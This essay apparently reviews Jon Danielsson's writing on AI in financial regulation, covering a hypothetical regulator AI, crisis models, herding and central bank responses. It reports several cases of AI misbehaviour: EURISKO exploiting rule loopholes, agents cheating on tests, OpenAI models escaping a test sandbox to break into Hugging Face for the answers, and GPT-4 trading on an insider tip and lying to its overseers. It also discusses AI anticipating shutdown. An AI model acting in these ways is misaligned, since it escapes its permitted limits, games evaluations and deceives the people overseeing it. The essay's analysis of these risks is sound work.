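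Danielsson's favourite example is EURISKO, an AI program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In 1981 it entered a naval war game and beat all its human opponents by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of the fleet more manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules, but the next year it found new loopholes and won again. It stopped competing only when the organisers told Lenat he was not welcome. A human admiral knows without being told that sinking one's own ships is unacceptable. The organisers could at least rewrite the rules between tournaments, whereas a central bank might discover in the middle of a crisis that BoB had found a similar loophole.

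By then it might be too late to switch BoB off. Danielsson expects BoB to perform well for years and cost less than human staff, and he expects officials to give it harder tasks as they come to trust it. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. Meanwhile, officials have less reason to maintain other plans, and BoB's internal picture of the financial system becomes harder for them to understand. If they suspect the picture is wrong, they may have no other source of information. Turning BoB off could also disrupt systems that depend on it. Danielsson and colleagues insisted on a kill switch in 2019, and wrote a year later that BoB needed one "but probably will not get one".

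Keeping a person in charge may not solve this. In his 2023 keynote, Danielsson warned that an AI could present its advice in a way that left officials no real choice. Two years later, he and Uthemann argued that human approval would be too slow in a crisis driven by AI, and proposed central bank lending that starts automatically when markets cross set thresholds. A simple trigger is easier to understand than BoB, but it still gives officials less time to intervene.

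The claim that BoB could not adjust its objectives is much less convincing now that officials can give a language model new instructions in ordinary words. The model can often interpret these correctly without a formula, but it does not always do what officials intend. Gray Swan, a security company, tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. These rates would not carry over directly to bank supervision, but the gap between them means a central bank's choice of model would matter a great deal.

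Danielsson's 2026 slides include a more serious case. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Danielsson writes that they did it to get the test's answers. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the models pursued a narrow goal by harmful means that nobody had intended, which is the problem EURISKO illustrates.

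Danielsson wrote in 2023 that nobody knows how AI reasons and that it cannot explain itself. Models now readily explain their decisions, but an explanation may not match what happened inside the model. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings, can only partly check whether it does. Jack Lindsey reported in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Officials could use similar monitors to catch some of BoB's errors, but they still could not prove to a court that BoB's stated reason for penalising a bank was the real one.

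### Optimisation against the system

Optimisation against the system means searching for gaps in the rules or in the regulator's attention, for profit or to do damage. BoB has to watch everything, while its opponent needs only one gap. In Danielsson and Uthemann's example, a bank uses AI to find a form of borrowing, perhaps through derivatives, that has the same economic effect as a loan but that the leverage rule treats differently. The bank stays within the law and looks safe in its reports.

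Human supervisors have the same problem, but BoB's speed and consistency could make it worse. If a bank can get an answer in seconds instead of days, it can submit thousands of slightly different proposals and record which ones BoB accepts. From the pattern, it can work out BoB's objectives and take risks that fall just short of triggering an alarm. Someone who wanted to damage the financial system could use the same method and wait for a moment of stress to attack.

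Programmers usually defend an AI against this by making its responses partly random. Human supervisors are already unpredictable because they differ from one another and interpret rules in different ways. But regulation has to be transparent and fair, and two banks with identical positions could hardly accept that one got permission and the other didn't because of a random number. Danielsson and his co-authors add that banks could estimate the odds by observing repeated decisions.

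Randomness could even help a persistent bank. Suppose BoB has a 30 per cent chance of approving a doubtful transaction and decides each application independently. A bank that submits ten nearly identical versions would have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

The fairness objection is much weaker against random inspections. BoB could apply the same rules to every bank and choose at random which ones to examine closely, so each would have the same chance of being inspected. Danielsson and his co-authors allow for randomness in "special cases", and this could reasonably be one. Inspections would make it riskier to hide a breach, but they would not stop a bank from openly exploiting a gap in the rules.

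The proposal to let BoB question the banks' programs has a similar weakness. A bank whose program answered that it would sell everything in a crisis might face stricter requirements, so the bank would have a reason to train it to give a more reassuring answer. BoB could check the answers against the program's behaviour on ordinary days, but the program would have no reason to sell everything on those days.

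## How the book relates to the journal papers

Danielsson worked out most of his argument about AI several years before the book. *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2017) already described a regulator that does routine supervision well, pushes banks towards the same methods and gives hostile traders a predictable opponent. The paper came out that November, the same month as the first VoxEU column, and ended with the words "Lower volatility and fatter tails". A working paper followed in June 2019 and the column about BoB in March 2020. "Artificial intelligence and systemic risk", in a 2022 volume of the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, appeared online in August 2021, about a year before *The Illusion of Control*. From 2023 Danielsson wrote mainly with Uthemann, and they paid more attention to the AI that banks use.

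The 2017 list of dangers included "endogenous complexity", meaning that traders keep making the financial system more complicated, often on purpose and where supervisors are not looking. By 2021, unknown-unknowns had replaced it. The journal article also leaves out a good argument from 2017 about experiments. Programs like AlphaZero improve by trying moves that look bad, but a regulator with few crises to learn from cannot safely create more. For example, no central bank would let BoB halve capital requirements for a year to see what happened.

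### From three problems to three consequences

In the 2022 article, Danielsson and colleagues start from three conceptual problems: people react to the regulator, the data are poor, and nobody can write down a fixed objective that covers unknown-unknowns. They derive three practical consequences from these problems: optimisation against the system, misplaced trust and procyclicality. The article thus treats unknown-unknowns, one of BoB's four failures in the 2020 column, as a cause of the other three.

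The first problem is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. People's decisions depend on the policy they face, so a pattern in past data may vanish once a government acts on it. The classic case is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Governments accepted more inflation in the hope of lowering unemployment. Workers and firms then changed how they set wages and prices, and inflation rose without any lasting fall in unemployment.

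BoB would have the same difficulty. Suppose past data show that the banks that fail are those that borrow heavily overnight, so BoB limits overnight borrowing. The banks then switch to one-week loans. BoB's data predate the limit, so it cannot learn from them how banks behave under it. Danielsson and colleagues make the general point that if nobody has ever taken action *a* in situation *x*, the data contain nothing about what *a* would do there. BoB would need a structural model, which predicts how people would respond from what they want and believe.

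Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations...*, later softened this objection. They accept that a statistical model can learn how people respond to policy changes if its training data include enough such changes. Governments have tried many policies, so AI should do much better than the models Lucas criticised. This seems right for ordinary regulation, which consists largely of variations on old rules. Past policies are less helpful in a crisis, when officials may have to invent something new, as Sweden did in 1992 when it separated its banks' good assets from the bad ones.

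The data have problems besides the small number of crises. Two banks may record the same transaction under different codes. An authority may be legally allowed to use its data to check compliance but not to control risk, and authorities are reluctant to share data, even within one country. Danielsson and colleagues expect the inconsistent records to improve slowly and worry more about the barriers to sharing. They add that political decisions shape every crisis and are very hard to quantify.

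"Keep the system safe" is a reasonable objective to give a central banker, who can work out what it means as events unfold. The authors think BoB would need a much more exact one, including how to weigh a loss to poor households against a loss to rich ones.

Central banks are often deliberately vague about which banks they would rescue, because banks that were promised a rescue would take more risk. This "constructive ambiguity" is harder for a machine with a fixed objective, and banks could use the triggers for its decisions to coordinate with one another.

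The conceptual problems therefore lead fairly directly to optimisation against the system. They also lead fairly directly to the problem of trust, since officials who cannot specify everything they want have to hope that BoB will fill the gaps sensibly. The argument for procyclicality needs a further premise, that banks' programs will converge on similar methods, and none of the three conceptual problems establishes it. Solving all three would not eliminate procyclicality either, because a program with a perfect model of how a crash works might still try to sell first.

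### Algorithms that learn to collude

The article's best evidence that programs can coordinate without instructions comes from an experiment that Calvano and co-authors published in 2020. They let independent reinforcement learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Danielsson and colleagues note that the owner of such an algorithm might not know it was colluding.

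Collusion of this kind is profitable because the sellers compete repeatedly. A seller that cuts its price wins customers today but may lose more when its rivals respond. Such arrangements are often illegal, and people find them hard to maintain. An algorithm can learn one from the prices it observes, without sending a message that an investigator could find.

However, the pricing algorithms had many rounds in which to learn, whereas Danielsson himself says that financial crises offer hardly any. The experiment is therefore better evidence for everyday market manipulation than for a joint panic such as a bank run. Danielsson and colleagues also accept that coordination can be good or bad. If banks' programs all learned to hold their assets rather than sell, the system would be safer.

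### What the book adds

The book and the article both argue that control that works on ordinary days encourages people to take risks it doesn't detect. The article takes most of the case against ordinary risk measurement for granted, while the book devotes eleven chapters to it before BoB appears, so a general reader can see that the trouble began long before AI, with human regulators and simple models. The book also covers the history, from the Amsterdam failure of 1763 onwards, and proposes a more diverse financial system. The article mentions that differences between banks are stabilising but doesn't propose a way to increase them. Its narrower advice is that authorities should heavily scrutinise AI in macroprudential policy and reject it where the problems arise.

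The article is more useful to someone who wants to dispute the argument, because it separates the premises. Danielsson and colleagues are also bolder in the article, where they suspect that these problems will remain "regardless of the trajectory of technology". That is a strong conclusion to draw from the systems of 2021.

### Six criteria for using AI

By 2023 the question had become more practical. Danielsson and Uthemann proposed six criteria for deciding where a financial authority should use AI:

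1. **Data:** does the AI have enough examples to learn from?
2. **Mutability:** do the rules stay fixed, or do officials change them as events unfold?
3. **Objectives:** can officials state clear aims and check the AI's actions against them?
4. **Authority:** could one official take the decision, or does it need a committee or several institutions?
5. **Responsibility:** if something goes wrong, is it clear which people are to blame?
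6. **Consequences:** how much damage would a mistake do?

Routine supervision and crises also differ in who decides and who is responsible. When a small bank fails, one authority mostly decides and responsibility is mostly clear. AI could compare ways of winding up the bank and find the cheapest. When a large bank fails, several authorities have to agree, politicians take charge and responsibility is often unclear. The law may also be an obstacle, as it was when Switzerland dealt with Credit Suisse in 2023. Danielsson and Uthemann think responsibility in a global crisis may be unclear even afterwards.

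Scarce data also make warnings unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that BoB detects 90 per cent of coming crises and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years. With one crisis year in 43, it would give on average 0.9 correct warnings and 4.2 false ones every 43 years. Officials who acted on every warning would restrict lending about five times for each crisis they had a chance to prevent.

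A weakness of the criteria is that they rate the task without considering how well humans do it. Human officials also have few crises to learn from and conflicting aims. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge this, and even say that crisis resolution is where AI could help people most. It would be fairer to ask whether officials do better with AI than without it. The criteria are still a good guide to where a mistake would be hard to notice or correct.

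### When AI stabilises markets and when it does not

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) replaced much of the earlier verbal argument with a game theory model. After a shock, investors either run, by selling or withdrawing their money, or stay. An investor who stays pays a cost *c* and receives *b* if there is no crisis. An investor who runs gets zero. The system's resilience, θ, is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis.

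Each investor has only a rough idea of θ and doesn't know what the others will do. At the tipping point, an investor regards every possible share of runners as equally likely, so the chance of avoiding a crisis is simply θ. Staying is then worth *b*θ − *c*, and the investor is indifferent when

θ* = c / b

If *c* is 2 and *b* is 5, the threshold is 0.4, and a shock causes a crisis if it leaves resilience below that level.

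AI affects this in three ways. First, better information leaves the threshold where it is but makes behaviour on either side more extreme. Suppose investors' estimates of resilience, θ, are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Then about 15 per cent of them run when resilience is 0.45 and 65 per cent when it is 0.35. With nearly perfect information, nobody runs in the first case and everybody does in the second. AI can therefore stabilise by removing needless selling after small shocks, and destabilise by making the run complete after large ones.

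The second effect comes from shared information. If investors rely heavily on the same public signal, the market can have two equilibria, and the same facts can lead to calm or to a run depending on what everyone expects. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely because programs share data and designs. But in the model, the outcome depends on how precise public information is compared with private information, and they have just argued that AI improves private information. The two effects oppose each other, and the model cannot determine which is larger.

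The third is speed. Let AI investors always get out in time, while people succeed only with probability *p*. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With the same *c* and *b* and a *p* of 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 for a market of people, 0.3 for a half-AI market and 0.4 for an all-AI market. If resilience is 0.25, the market of people would get through the shock but the half-AI market would not. This is because people who fail to get out leave their money in, which helps the system survive.

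The term in square brackets is the average chance of getting out. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that slower people make AI more likely to start a run, but in this formula, replacing those people with more AI raises the threshold further. Anything else that made selling easier would have the same effect.

Danielsson and Uthemann support the claim that a crisis could shrink from days to minutes with an argument outside the model, which has no measure of elapsed time. They argue that people need time to gather information, agree on a response and carry it out, and that AI can shorten each step. Each program also takes its rivals' speed into account, so it acts without waiting. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when fairly simple trading algorithms withdrew from the market at the same time. AI could do this across many markets at once and adapt as it went.

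The idea goes back to 2017, when Danielsson and colleagues expected crises to develop "orders of magnitude more rapidly". They also noted that no flash crash had come close to being systemic, which is still the main reservation about the speed argument. Prices can collapse in minutes, but a systemic crisis also involves failed banks and lost lending, which take longer to damage the economy. The argument is most convincing for the hours in which a central bank might still stop the selling.

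### Advice to the authorities

Danielsson and Uthemann's advice in their 2025 crisis paper follows from that concern. They recommend that authorities build their own AI expertise, connect their systems directly to the banks' systems, keep a register of the AI that banks use for critical functions, and set up lending facilities that start automatically. In the model, automatic lending can rule out some runs. If the programs can predict that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, a strategy that is profitable only after a larger fall is no longer worth trying.

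The links between systems would extend a stress exercise that the Bank of England ran in 2024, in which firms could change their plans as they learned how others had reacted. AI could run many more rounds, much faster. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson adds that the divisions responsible for financial stability should lead this work rather than leave it to the IT department. He doubts that most authorities can afford to match private systems and suggests working with vendors in their own countries. The earlier paper with Uthemann reports that the median pay of data and AI specialists at US banks was $901,000 in 2022, which helps explain his doubt.

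Some of this fits the book well. A register would show whether too many banks depend on one supplier, which anyone worried about monoculture would want to know. Emergency lending also fits, since it is meant for the crises that regulators will not prevent.

Other parts fit badly with Danielsson's earlier work. He proposes that authorities in several countries jointly train a single AI engine through federated learning, in which each keeps its data at home and shares only the model's parameters. In 2023, he and Uthemann had warned that mistakes become systemic when supervisors rely on one engine, and advised them to consult several vendors. The direct links raise a similar problem, since the 2017 paper predicted that standard interfaces between regulators' and banks' systems would standardise risk measures and so increase procyclicality. Automatic lending also gives up the constructive ambiguity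 that the 2022 article praised, since banks that know what triggers the lending can count on it and take more risk.

Danielsson has also changed his mind about explanations, at least for banks. The 2022 article required a macroprudential AI to explain its reasoning to its supervisors. In the 2025 column, he tells authorities to stop insisting on explainable models in the private sector, because competition will force banks to adopt AI anyway.

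The change is understandable, since a regulator that refuses to use AI would still face banks that do. But in the book, Danielsson distrusts officials who think more information and faster intervention will give them control, and the new advice would give them both. The advice would be closer to the book if each authority used a different system and could use the links to ask questions but not to impose a common answer.

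### What central banks and other researchers think

*AI and systemic risk*, a World Commerce Review column by members of the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, describes the committee's 2025 report. Cecchetti and colleagues ask how the properties of AI interact with known sources of systemic risk, and then look for market failures and externalities, which are costs that a firm imposes on others without paying for them. For example, a bank that sells in a panic imposes such a cost when it pushes down the value of other firms' assets.

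This is a more conventional starting point than Danielsson's, and it leaves more room for ordinary regulation. He argues that penalties lose their force once algorithms make the decisions, because an algorithm does not care about a fine or its reputation. But the bank's owners do care, and they can include expected fines in the program's objective, although harm that nobody thought to include is a harder problem.

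An experiment by Scheurer and co-authors shows that even an explicit prohibition may fail. As Danielsson and Uthemann recount, the researchers told GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied to its overseers about doing so. The experiment involved one model acting alone, so it is evidence about misconduct, not herding.

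The Bank of England is now studying herding directly. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee to reject its charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs. In *Agents of change*, a speech that June, Breeden (2026) said the Bank was working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. One project, Logos, puts agents based on language models into a simulated market.

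AI agents could herd more than people do, or less. Agents that share a model may sell on the same signal, as Danielsson expects. But people often follow a crowd out of fear, or because being wrong alone is bad for a career, and an agent that gave proper weight to its own information might herd less. A useful experiment would compare people and agents given the same information, and vary how many of the agents share a model. It would need to include severe stress, since Danielsson predicts calm behaviour the rest of the time.

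Breeden shares several of Danielsson's worries. In the speech she said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Unlike Danielsson, Breeden was most immediately concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and she said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. If so, the conditions for Danielsson's fast crisis were not yet in place in mid-2026, though the risk could grow quickly.

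They also differ on emergency stops. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or halt trading across a whole market, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. Six months earlier, Danielsson (2025) had argued in *AI and financial stability* that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevented, and that AI might anticipate it. His objection is strongest against switching off a system that banks need for their daily work. A pause in trading is less drastic because it leaves those systems running. But programs that predict a pause have a reason to sell before it begins.
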